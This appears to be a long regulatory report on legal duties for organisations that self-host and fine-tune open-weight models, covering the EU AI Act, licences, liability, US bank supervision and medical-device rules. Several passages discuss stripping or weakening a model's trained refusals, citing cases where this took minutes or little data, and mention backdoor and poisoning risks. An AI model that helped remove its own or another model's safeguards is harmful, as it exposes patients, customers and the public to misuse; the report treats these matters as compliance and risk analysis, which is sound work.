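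Many incidents will begin outside the organisation, when someone publishes a new weakness. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft and Nvidia recommend watching for newly reported vulnerabilities, new misuse techniques and changes to the sites that distribute models. They also warn that attackers may act on the same information, so the organisation has to assess it promptly. This job needs a named person and a deputy to cover absences.

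TechRadar also suggests rehearsing for the loss of computing capacity or the theft of passwords. A hospital could start by switching the model off on a normal working day and timing how long patient discharges take. If the junior doctors have never written a discharge letter without the model, the duty manager will hesitate to switch it off in a real emergency.

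## Who is legally responsible for a modified model

An organisation that changes an open-weight model is responsible for how it uses the result, but it very rarely counts as the model's maker under EU law. It can still take on a maker's duties for the system it builds around the model. Whether it does depends mainly on what the system is for, and much less on how the organisation trained the model or whether that training weakened the model's refusals.

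The EU AI Act is the most detailed general law on these questions. Cooley calls it a notable exception among regulatory frameworks, many of which don't yet distinguish open-weight models from closed ones. The Act distinguishes models, such as gpt-oss-120b, from systems, which are working products that combine a model with instructions, filters and an interface. A provider develops a model or system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, while a deployer uses a system in its work. One organisation can be both, and providers have most of the duties. The Act doesn't cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so armed forces have to look to other law.

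### What the original developer owes

The developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the authorities and give information to companies that build on the model. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. A developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative there.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that a developer that releases its model under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to supply either kind of documentation or appoint a representative, but still needs the copyright policy and the training summary. The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", a category for the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, or basic calculations.

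To qualify, the developer must publish the weights under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model, and can't charge for any of this. The licence can't ban commercial use or require users to get a separate licence once they have a certain number of customers. The developer can still sell optional support.

Under the exemption, the developer of a fully open model may have to give a bank less information about the model than a developer with a restrictive licence would.

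The duties are settled law, but the guidelines are only the Commission's interpretation, which the EU's Court of Justice could reject. However, the Commission enforces this part of the Act and bases its enforcement on the guidelines. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### When a modifier becomes the provider of a model

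The Act doesn't specify when someone who changes a model becomes its provider. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) describes the Commission's guidelines as an attempt to fill that gap. Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modifier used more than a third as many computing operations as went into training the original.

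The guidelines give a formula for estimating this for many language models:

Operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens.

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model with 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens:

6 × 70 billion × 100 million = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations.

If the developer trained the original on 15 trillion tokens, that took:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

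The hospital's share is about 0.0007%. Both calculations use the same number of parameters, so the share depends only on the number of tokens, and the hospital would need 5 trillion tokens to reach a third.

| Training of the 70-billion-parameter model | Tokens | Operations | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital's fine-tuning, one pass | 100 million | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | 0.0007% |
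| The same data, four passes | 400 million | 1.7 × 10²⁰ | 0.003% |
| Fallback threshold | 79 billion | 3.3 × 10²² | 0.5% |
| One-third threshold | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 33.3% |

If a modifier can't find out or estimate how much computing the developer used, a fallback threshold applies. It is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other model. The Commission generally regards a language model as general-purpose above 10²³ operations.

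The hospital in the earlier cost example handles 25 million tokens of notes and letters a month, so it would take four months to collect 100 million tokens and more than 16,000 years to collect 5 trillion. The formula is less accurate for models like gpt-oss-120b, which use only some of their parameters for each token, but no plausible correction would bring the hospital near the threshold.

An organisation that crossed the threshold would only have to document its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original model had systemic risk, the organisation would also have to notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. These duties could apply even if the organisation kept the model in-house. The Commission counts internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights, which would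 cover much of what banks and hospitals do.

### Large changes in refusals from little training

The compute test measures how much training someone did, which is a poor indicator of how much the model's refusals changed. In Paramkusham's experiments, training on fewer than 10,000 medical questions lowered one small model's refusal rate by about ten percentage points. The Financial Times reporters stripped the safeguards from Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model like the one in the example, in less than ten minutes. Both changes would take far less than a third of the original training compute.

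The European Commission's general criterion could arguably still cover such a change, because the compute test is only "indicative" and removing the refusals from a model with systemic risk might significantly increase that risk. But the Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they exceed the one-third compute threshold. The argument for coverage is weaker still for smaller models, because removing refusals changes which requests a model answers more than what it is able to do. An organisation that plans to remove the refusals from one of the largest models should get legal advice, but a hospital that tunes a smaller model on its letters can reasonably rely on the threshold.

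The gap is also less important than it seems, because most of a model provider's duties concern documentation and copyright. Classifying the hospital as a provider would create more paperwork about its letters but would not require the model to refuse anything.

The Act now gives refusals some legal weight in one area. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, bans certain AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images or audio of identifiable people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and covers systems intended to produce such material, as well as systems that could foreseeably produce it and lack reasonable safeguards. The preamble lists refusal training, filters and abuse detection as possible safeguards. An organisation that builds an image generator on a reduced-refusal model and puts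 it into service could therefore break the law even if nobody there wants such images. An organisation that only uses someone else's system breaks the ban only if it uses the system to produce such material.

The original developer is responsible only for results that users can get "without requiring significant technical modification". Removing safeguards in ten minutes changes a model's behaviour a lot but takes little technical work, and the regulation doesn't specify whether "significant" refers to the change in behaviour or the amount of work. Models that produce only text are mostly outside the ban.

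### When the use is high-risk

The Act's strictest rules for ordinary organisations apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess loan applications. The provider of such a system has to manage its risks, document it, build in logging and human oversight, and complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the requirements.

A bank that builds its own credit-scoring system on downloaded weights is likely to be the system's provider, whether or not it changed the weights. Under the Commission's guidelines, whoever integrates a model into a system and puts it into service may be the system's provider.

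Article 25 covers systems that someone else has already supplied. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it rebrands the system, substantially modifies it, or changes its purpose in a way that makes it high-risk.

| What the organisation does | Likely position under the Act | How settled this is |
|---|---|---|
| Builds credit scoring on an unaltered open-weight model | Provider of a high-risk system | Follows from the Act's definitions and the Commission's guidelines |
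| Puts its own name on a credit-scoring system it bought | Provider, under Article 25 | Settled by the Act's text |
| Turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants | Provider, under Article 25 | The rule is settled, but it's less clear when informal use by a few staff counts |
| Fine-tunes a credit-scoring system it bought, which weakens the refusals | Provider if the change is a substantial modification | Unsettled |
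| Removes refusals from a model used only to detect financial fraud | No high-risk duties for that use | Fairly clear, because the Act excludes fraud detection from its credit category |

The answer in the unsettled row depends on what counts as a "substantial modification". The Act uses the term for a change that the original conformity assessment didn't foresee and that affects the system's compliance or its purpose. Weakening refusals would plausibly count if the original provider had relied on them to meet a requirement, for example to stop users from extracting other customers' data. It probably wouldn't count in a system that only turns a form into a score, because such a system doesn't rely on refusals. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (June 2026), a paper from a think tank on regulation in Europe, reported that the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines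 on substantial modification and on how responsibility is shared along the supply chain.

A system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk. Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that the Commission opened a consultation on draft guidance about this on 19 May 2026. The law firm Arthur Cox reads the draft as confirming that human involvement doesn't change the classification, so a bank can't avoid the rules by having a clerk approve each loan. Another firm, Slaughter and May, takes it to mean that a provider can't disclaim high-risk uses while positioning its product for them. These are lawyers' readings of a draft, and the final version could differ.

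### The new dates and the grace period

The 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 25, to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval under EU law. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the sensitive uses, and warns organisations against treating the delay as a broad pause on AI regulation. For instance, the duties of model developers already apply.

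A system already in service when the high-risk rules start to apply to it is exempt until someone significantly changes its design. Slaughter and May give 2 August 2026 as the cut-off, but they were describing the text before the amendment. The version now in force uses the later dates. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

Suppose a bank puts a credit-scoring system into service in November 2027 and fine-tunes it every quarter on new data. It is unclear whether the first update after the deadline would count as a significant change in design, because the regulation doesn't define the term. Replacing the underlying model with a newer one would be more likely to count. The rule therefore gives the bank a reason to keep the old model, even if the newer one is safer.

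### Getting information from the developer

A bank that becomes the provider of a system it bought will need information from the company that made it. Under the amended Article 25, the original provider must hand over sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and allow access for testing. It can avoid these duties by clearly stating that customers must not change its system into a high-risk one. The bank should check for such a statement before it buys, because if it made that change anyway, it would have a provider's duties without the original provider's help.

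Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the supplier of any model in it, covering the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, but the exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models. Read literally, the article requires a bank that downloads gpt-oss-120b for credit scoring to have such an agreement with OpenAI. The licence the bank accepted by downloading the model might count, but most licences don't provide for this kind of help. The 2026 amendment also allows fines for breaching this duty, so the question will need to be resolved before December 2027.

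Article 25 therefore covers only some of the cases the compute test misses. It applies to a credit-scoring system whose refusals have been substantially weakened, but not to the fraud analysts, security teams and researchers who have the strongest reasons to want a reduced-refusal model. Sector rules, such as bank supervision and medical-device law, cover some of the rest.

### Licences that protect safeguards

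A developer's licence can also forbid users from removing safeguards. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no clause about refusals. A 2025 version of Nvidia's Open Model License, however, ended the rights of any user who disabled a guardrail without adding a similar one suited to the user's purpose. Under such a term, a bank that removes refusals but installs and tests a guard model has a fair argument that it complied.

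A licence that forbids reducing the effectiveness of a safeguard might also cover accidental weakening, so a hospital could breach it by fine-tuning a model on discharge letters. The developer would be unlikely to find out or to care, but the hospital's lawyers should read the clause before training starts.

A developer whose licence bans removing refusals might also lose its open-source exemption under the AI Act. The Commission's guidelines allow an open-source licence to restrict dangerous uses if the restrictions are proportionate and based on objective criteria. But they also require that anyone be free to alter the model, which such a ban restricts. The guidelines don't cover this case.

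Cooley recommends checking several other terms:

- Some licences treat internal use differently from use in a product for customers, so a model approved for a bank's staff may need a fresh review before the bank offers it to the public.
- Some require anyone who adapts the model to release the result on the same open terms, which a bank may not want to do with a model trained on its complaints.
- A copy from an intermediary comes with a licensing history, and the organisation should find out what rights and obligations came with it.

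An organisation that breaches a model's licence can lose the right to use the model, and the developer may sue. The strength of such a claim is uncertain, partly because courts haven't settled whether copyright protects model weights. Because the licence is between the developer and the user, a hospital patient who suffers harm can't usually enforce it, though she might cite a breach as evidence that the hospital was careless.

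### The missing indemnity

A bank that hosts its own model without a vendor's indemnity will often have to pay the whole cost of a customer's claim. Cooley advises companies to make up for the missing protection with human review, documentation and technical checks, although these only reduce the chance of a claim and don't cover its cost.

If a bank hires a consultancy to fine-tune the model, it can ask the consultancy to cover losses caused by that work, including losses from weakened refusals. A managed host might offer contractual protection for its service but would probably exclude changes the bank made to the model. The bank should also tell its insurer that it has removed safeguards, because the insurer may refuse to pay if it learns this only after a claim.

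The copyright risk is probably smaller than many deployers fear. Cooley notes that current lawsuits over training data generally involve developers rather than the companies that use their models. But the law is unsettled, and a deployer can face a claim if its model's output closely resembles someone's protected work.

### Negligence after a deliberate removal

No court seems to have ruled yet on harm caused by an organisation removing a model's refusals. This section applies ordinary legal principles, and the details differ between countries. The European Commission withdrew its proposal for a directive on AI liability in 2025, so national law decides most such claims in the EU.

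Someone who sues an organisation for negligence generally has to show that it owed them a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused them harm. Suppose a hospital removes refusals from a model so that its toxicologists can use it, then gives all 5,000 employees access. A cleaner uses the model's answers to poison a patient. The hospital clearly owed the patient a duty of care. The patient could argue that the hospital knew what the refusals were for, because it had removed them, and that it had no reason to give a cleaner access to the modified model.

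The hospital would have a much better defence if it had let only its toxicologists use the model and had kept records of tests showing that other models couldn't do the work. Removing refusals isn't careless in itself, and a court would probably ask whether the replacement controls were reasonable. The hospital could also argue that the employee's crime, not the software, caused the injury. That argument is weaker if misuse by staff was the danger the refusals guarded against.

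Open weights make it easier to investigate whether removing the safeguards made a difference in such a case. The patient's expert can download the original model and send it the employee's request several times. If the original nearly always refuses, that is good evidence that the removal made a difference, although the employee might have found the same information elsewhere. If the original usually answers, the patient will struggle to blame the removal. The expert needs the exact request and settings, which makes the hospital's logs very important.

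A hospital that weakened refusals by accident is in a better legal position than one that did so deliberately, but it could still be liable. Researchers published evidence in 2023 that training can weaken refusals unintentionally, so a court could find that a careful hospital would have tested the model after training. Being below the compute threshold is no defence, because the Commission states in its guidelines that they do not apply to liability law.

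### Product liability

Under product liability, an injured person has to show that a defective product caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 expressly includes software and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, can be liable as its manufacturer.

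A hospital that removes a model's refusals and offers it to patients as a chatbot could fit that description. If only its own staff use the model, it's less clear that the hospital has put a product into service under the directive. The original developer would argue that the defect arose after the weights left its control. It might also rely on the directive's exception for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, though this is harder for a company that publishes free models to attract customers to its paid ones.

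Individuals can claim compensation under the directive for death, injury, damage to property and some loss of data, but not for purely financial losses. A patient injured by a hospital's chatbot could therefore have a claim, while a customer whose bank wrongly refused her a loan would have to rely on other law, such as discrimination, consumer credit or data protection law.

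## How bank supervisors treat self-hosted models

Bank supervisors mainly want to know what a bank uses a model for and what would happen if it went wrong. Running the model in-house resolves some of their concerns about outside suppliers, but the bank must deal with the rest itself. American regulators published two important documents on the subject in 2026. Neither is binding, and the earlier one does not cover language models.

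### The April 2026 guidance

On 17 April 2026, three American regulators replaced the model risk guidance that banks had followed since 2011. They were the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* covers how banks list and validate their models and monitor them in use. Validation means checking, normally before first use, whether a model performs as expected and where it fails.

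The agencies' guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which takes actions, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore covers a conventional fraud-scoring model but not a language model that summarises complaints. Guard models are harder to classify. One that returns only a score resembles a traditional statistical model, but gpt-oss-safeguard is a language model that writes out its reasoning.

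A bank must still control its language models despite the exclusion. The agencies say a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls for anything the guidance leaves out. They promise not to criticise a bank for departing from the guidance, but they may still act against violations of law or unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. A bank that lost customers' money through an untested language model could hardly defend itself by citing the exclusion.

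The guidance is still useful by analogy, especially its advice on vendor models. The agencies recognise that a bank may not receive a vendor's code or data, but still recommend that it understand the model's design, development data and performance. If the bank customises the model, they recommend that it document, justify and evaluate the changes as part of validation. A bank applying this advice to an open-weight model would treat fine-tuning as a customisation and retest the model afterwards.

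The agencies' guidance doesn't mention open weights or removed safeguards. The agencies define a model as something that turns data into "quantitative estimates", and validation largely compares those estimates with actual outcomes. A refusal isn't an estimate, so a bank could follow the guidance closely and never test whether its model still refuses anything.

The OCC announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies issuing the guidance also planned to ask the public for information about banks' use of generative and agentic AI. In the same bulletin, the OCC withdrew a 2021 statement on models that banks use to detect money laundering.

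### Bulletin 2026-54

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the US government's new name for AI under a September executive order, and the term covers even a small model that sorts complaints.

The bulletin introduces a framework for examiners, the OCC staff who inspect banks. The OCC (2026) groups the framework's 16 components of risk management under six pillars: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. It says it prepared the text with the help of AI, and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

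The OCC states that its framework establishes no supervisory expectations or enforceable standards, and that banks are not expected to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Examiners may still refer to it during an examination, as the law firm Jones Day notes in *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026). An examiner therefore has no basis for criticising a bank just because it lacks one of the 16 components, but could use the framework to find a weakness and then criticise it under rules that already bind the bank.

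The agencies expect the April guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The framework has no such threshold, according to a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For Bank Use Of “Super Intelligence”* (2026). A bank with $2 billion in assets that runs an open-weight model should be ready for questions about it, though the OCC tells examiners to take a bank's size and complexity into account. State-chartered banks have different examiners, for whom the Conference of State Bank Supervisors released its own AI framework in September 2026.

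The OCC's main principle is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of failure or misuse grow. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. A model's size and whether its weights are open therefore matter less than what the bank lets it do.

The OCC illustrates this principle with four tiers. Tier 1 is for the most critical uses, where the AI has significant autonomy and could affect customers or money. Tier 4 is for the lowest-risk uses, which people control and which expose no customer or financial data. The OCC doesn't attach fixed controls to each tier or require a scoring formula, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026).

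### In-house models, outside models and changes

*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, lists seven factors that determine the tier: the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, its effect on customers or finances, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, explainability, and provenance. Greenberg Traurig says provenance includes whether the bank relies on in-house or third-party models and services. This is broader than a file's provenance, which a hash and a signature can help establish.

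A self-hosted open-weight model is partly third-party, because another company made it, and partly in-house, because the bank runs it and may have changed it. Listing it in the bank's inventory only as in-house hides the bank's dependence on the developer, while listing it only as third-party may lead readers to assume that somebody else maintains it. The inventory should therefore name the developer, the host and whoever fine-tuned the model.

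Greenberg Traurig reports that a bank generally remains responsible for the risks of AI when it outsources development or hosting. The firm also warns that a vendor may have built its product on a model from a company with which the bank has no contract. A bank could be running an open-weight model without knowing it, if the model came inside software the bank bought and installed on its own servers.

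Supervisors pay particular attention to changes to a model. The OCC suggests that a bank may document a system's purpose and limits before deployment and again after a material change, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Steptoe adds that validating a system once may not be enough if model updates, prompts or a third party's modifications can change its behaviour. A bank that runs a downloaded model avoids a vendor's unannounced updates, but its own engineers may still rewrite the standing instructions without thinking of this as a change to the model.

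A system's risk can also rise without any change to its weights. If the bank gives a drafting assistant access to customer accounts, the assistant may immediately belong in a different risk tier.

The OCC does not mention open weights or removed refusals when it defines its six pillars. The closest fit is the control pillar, which covers controls that may prevent "unauthorized, inappropriate, or unsafe actions". Trained refusals arguably belong there, since they stop some misuse. On that reading, fine-tuning that weakens refusals weakens one of the bank's controls, and the bank should be able to show an examiner what replaced it. But an examiner could reasonably ignore refusals in a system that only fills in a form.

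The rules on suppliers may also change. The OCC proposed new guidance on third-party risk for community banks in September 2026. Newsroom America reports that regulators extended the comment period for proposed third-party guidance in November. Banks that plan to self-host mainly to avoid supplier checks may find that those checks have become lighter.

### Questions about Chinese models

In October 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC were questioning banks of all sizes about advanced AI, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report. The agencies asked whether banks use Chinese-developed technology, what limits they place on autonomous systems, and how they can shut those systems down. The report relies on unnamed sources, who said regulators were still gathering information and had not yet told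 lenders what to do. The agencies declined to comment.

A bank that runs Kimi K3 on its own servers therefore shouldn't read the question as a ban, but it must answer it correctly. That can be difficult, because some of Nvidia's Nemotron models build on weights from Alibaba's Qwen family. A compliance officer who checked only the name on the download page would answer "no", and an examiner with a tool for tracing a model's ancestry could show that the answer was wrong.

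The question "Do you use Chinese technology?" also combines several concerns. Self-hosting can keep customer data away from the developer, but it doesn't rule out a backdoor or future sanctions. A good answer would cover where the data goes, who made the weights, which tests the bank ran and how long it would take to switch to another model.

### Britain and the euro zone

European supervisors seem more worried about recovery from an attack. According to the same Reuters report, British supervisors are encouraging the largest banks to consider "bare metal" recovery plans, which provide for systems that are entirely independent of a bank's main technology and can take over if attackers compromise it. The authorities intend to work with the industry rather than add requirements. The Bank of England declined to comment.

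Self-hosting makes this kind of recovery more expensive. A bank can easily keep a clean copy of the model file, but it also needs spare processors to run it and copies of the guard model, settings and instructions. These must all be kept outside the main network, or the attackers may reach them too. A bank that uses a vendor's model could connect to the vendor from its recovery system, if the vendor's service is still running. For many tasks, the cheapest option is probably to work without AI until the main systems return.

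In July 2026, the European Central Bank gave lenders until the end of October to produce plans for countering cyber threats that use AI, including through better backup and recovery. One of Reuters' sources said supervisors were also asking euro zone banks to map their use of AI, internally and at suppliers, and to make sure they could switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way. That map should include self-hosted models as well as vendors' models, and the models most likely to be missing from it are those a team downloaded without telling anyone.

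The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, covers a bank's own technology as well as its technology suppliers. A bank that moves a model in-house has one fewer supplier contract to manage, but it has to protect and test the new servers as part of its own systems. If it rents those servers from a cloud company, it still has that company to manage as a supplier.

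Reuters reports that British supervisors, like American ones, want banks to use frontier AI to find and patch weaknesses faster. This may also discourage self-hosting, because the strongest models are closed. European banks have already complained about limited access to Anthropic's Mythos. A bank that allowed only self-hosted models would have to find and patch weaknesses with less capable ones, which is another reason to use both self-hosted and closed models.

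### A fraud assistant under the six pillars

Suppose a national bank runs an open-weight model on its own servers to help 60 fraud investigators. The bank has fine-tuned it on 20,000 closed case files. The model summarises evidence, explains how a type of fraud works and drafts reports, but it can't contact customers or move money. The system and its figures are invented.

The table lists evidence that an examiner could ask for. It applies the OCC's pillars to this system and is not an official checklist.

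| Pillar | What the examiner needs to find out | Evidence the bank could show |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the assistant may do, and for whom | A written purpose with limits that someone can test, and an inventory entry with the owner's name and the model's hash |
| Risk | What happens if it is wrong or someone misuses it | The chosen tier with reasons, the origin of the weights, and a list of changes that require a new assessment |
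| Control | What prevents unsafe use | Refusal tests before and after tuning, the guard's error rates on investigators' requests, and a record of which case files went into training |
| Oversight | Who watches it and who is accountable | The responsible executive's name, monthly figures on alerts, and a sample of summaries that investigators had to correct |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can stop it and keep working | A timed shutdown, a successful return to an earlier version, and a day of casework without the assistant |
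| Assurance | How the bank knows that the controls still work | An internal audit report, tests by people outside the team, and one case traced from the first request to the final decision |

The purpose needs precise wording. *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, quotes the OCC's suggestion that a bank state a system's limits "in terms that can be tested rather than as a general capability description". For example, a bank can test "summarises only cases assigned to the person asking" by having an investigator ask about a colleague's case, whereas "supports fraud investigations" is too vague to test.

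The OCC also notes that activity outside the approved purpose may count as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. If an investigator uses the assistant to write an accurate, polite letter to a customer, the bank should still record the incident, because the next letter might tell a suspect that he is under investigation.

The training data needs its own review. American law generally forbids banks to reveal that they have reported a customer's suspicious activity to the authorities, and case files may contain such reports. Since a fine-tuned model can repeat its training data, people who question the assistant might learn about reports they aren't allowed to see. The bank should remove references to these reports before training, because they would be very hard to remove from the weights afterwards. It should then try to make the trained model reveal any it missed.

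The examiner could also ask about refusals. Suppose that the original model refused 380 of 400 requests that it should always refuse, and the tuned model refuses 340. The bank puts a guard in front of it, which catches 54 of the 60 requests that the model now answers:

Requests stopped: 340 + 54 = 394 of 400, or 98.5%.

The bank can't fairly report this as an improvement on the original model's 95%, because the original didn't have a guard. If the same guard had caught 90% of the original's 20 failures, only 2 requests would have got through, against 6 now. A careful examiner would ask for both figures, and for how often the guard wrongly flags legitimate questions, since investigators routinely ask about crime. The bank can reasonably accept 6 failures out of 400 if only 60 named investigators can use the system and somebody reads the logs.

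If the bank lets the assistant release fraud holds, which are temporary blocks on suspicious payments, the risk is much higher even though the model file and its hash stay the same. Greenberg Traurig lists releasing fraud holds among the uses that may get closer attention from examiners.

The bank then has to choose how people supervise the releases. Under what the OCC calls human-in-the-loop control, somebody approves each one before it happens. With 500 holds a day and two minutes for each review, the work comes to:

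500 × 2 minutes = 1,000 minutes, or about 16.7 hours a day.

If each person reviews for six and a half hours, the bank needs three reviewers. Under human-on-the-loop control, the assistant acts by itself while somebody monitors it and can intervene. This is cheaper, but a reviewer who checks a screen every ten minutes would see about ten releases at a time. If the payments are instant, she can stop the assistant but can't get the money back. The OCC counts such monitoring as oversight only if the person has a practical ability to intervene, so the bank would probably need reviewers to approve at least the large payments before release.

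### Whether inspectable weights make validation easier

Advocates of self-hosting can point out that the April guidance treats missing code and data as a difficulty with vendor models, and that a bank with the weights is missing less. The agencies also accept that interpretability measures, or comparisons with other models, may be more practical than a theoretical explanation of how a model works. A self-hosting bank can use both of these alternatives. It can also keep the original model indefinitely and compare it with each tuned version, whereas a vendor may retire the version that the bank first tested.

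Conventional validation may be insufficient for systems that change often or rely on another company's model, according to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*. A downloaded model avoids the first of these problems unless the bank changes it often, for example by fine-tuning it every month.

However, access to the weights doesn't enable the bank to explain why the fraud assistant called one customer suspicious. It also isn't enough to meet the agencies' recommendation that banks understand a model's development data, which open-weight developers usually don't publish. A closed vendor may disclose just as little, but the bank can at least ask for information during contract negotiations.

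The case against self-hosting is mostly about work. The National Law Review lists points that the OCC encourages banks to consider about their AI suppliers, and self-hosting affects each one differently:

- **Access to the bank's data:** the developer has none, so this concern largely disappears.
- **Notice of changes to the model:** the bank makes the changes, so it needs its own procedure for approving and recording them.
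- **Rights to test, restrict or stop the system:** the bank has the practical ability to do all three, subject to the model's licence.
- **Responsibility for errors and harm to customers:** there may be no supplier to share the cost.

The framework also covers threats such as data and model poisoning, according to a separate National Law Review article. A self-hosting bank has no vendor to warn it about these threats.

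Self-hosting can also make independent validation harder. The agencies recommend "effective challenge", which means critical review by people with enough expertise, independence and authority to get a model changed. A bank's experts can review a vendor's model from outside, but if the bank does the fine-tuning, those experts may be the people who did it, and they shouldn't validate their own work. A large bank can set up a second team. If a small bank has only two engineers who understand the model, one could tune it and the other test it, but they probably share an office and a manager, and the tester will find it awkward to reject a colleague's work. Paying an outside firm to test the model would be safer, although the bank would then have a supplier to oversee again.

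## How health regulators and governments treat self-hosted models

Medical regulators, like bank supervisors, mostly care what a model is for. If a hospital uses the same open-weight model to plan staff rotas and to suggest drug doses, only the second use is likely to make it a medical device. Governments also care where a model comes from, and much of what the US government has published about open weights concerns Chinese models.

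### When a language model becomes a medical device

In the United States, the EU and the UK, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating disease. OpenAI publishes gpt-oss-120b without such a purpose, but a hospital gives it one by connecting it to patient records and telling doctors to consult it about treatment.

American law excludes some software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a medical device. The software must be for health professionals, it must not analyse medical images, and the professionals must be able to review the basis for each recommendation so that they don't rely mainly on the software. The last condition is hard for a language model to meet, even if the hospital has the weights. A system that shows the blood test and the guideline behind each suggestion is more likely to meet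 it. The exclusion doesn't cover chatbots that advise patients directly.

Software that drafts discharge letters could count as a medical device in England but not in the United States. In the United States, a tool that only rearranges a doctor's notes is probably ordinary office software and needs no approval. Under the NHS's 2025 guidance on AI scribes, which listen to consultations and draft the notes, summarising with generative AI is likely to make a product a medical device.

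The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher. An independent organisation, called a notified body, normally has to assess these devices before they are sold. The EU AI Act's high-risk duties also apply to many of them.

### Models that a hospital tunes for itself

The EU lets hospitals make devices for their own patients without a notified body. Article 5(5) of the Medical Device Regulation sets the conditions, and the main ones are:

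- The hospital doesn't transfer the device to another legal entity or make it on an industrial scale.
- It makes and uses the device under a suitable quality management system.
- It documents why no equivalent device on the market can meet its patients' specific needs at an appropriate level of performance.
- It keeps detailed records of the design, purpose and performance, and publishes a declaration about the device.
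- It reviews experience from clinical use and corrects any problems.

The device must also meet the regulation's general safety and performance requirements, so the exemption removes the outside assessor but not most of the compliance work. The third condition is probably the hardest to meet. If a hospital wants a reduced-refusal model for its toxicologists and the tool counts as a device, it has to test approved products first and show that they can't do the job. It can't justify a home-made dosing assistant on the grounds that it costs less than a commercial one.

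A hospital could easily break the first condition by accident, because researchers often publish their tuned models. If it uploaded its dosing model for others to download, it would probably no longer qualify. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the regulation, so a hospital should check the current text before relying on any of these conditions.

Great Britain is more lenient than the EU, whose rules Northern Ireland follows. A British hospital that makes a device and uses it only on its own patients generally doesn't place it on the market, so the device regulations mostly don't apply. In England, the NHS standard for digital systems, DCB0160, still requires the hospital to name a clinical safety officer and keep a hazard log. Weakened refusals would obviously belong in that log if staff can ask the system anything.

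The United States has no direct equivalent of Article 5(5). Its rules exempt licensed practitioners from registering with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if they make or alter devices only for use in their own practice. It's unclear whether a hospital with 5,000 employees can rely on an exemption written for individual doctors, dentists and optometrists.

### Changes after approval

An approval covers the model the manufacturer submitted. In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Fine-tuning can affect both, so a manufacturer that retrained its model every quarter could have to apply for clearance each time.

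The FDA can avoid this by approving a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The plan describes which changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will test each one, and why the changes are safe. It might allow retraining on new letters as long as the model still gets at least 98% of doses right on a fixed test. It would be sensible for a manufacturer to include a refusal test in the same plan, because medical fine-tuning affects refusals unpredictably.

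The EU AI Act's exception for changes that the original assessment foresaw works similarly. The notified body that assessed a device normally has to review other significant changes to it.

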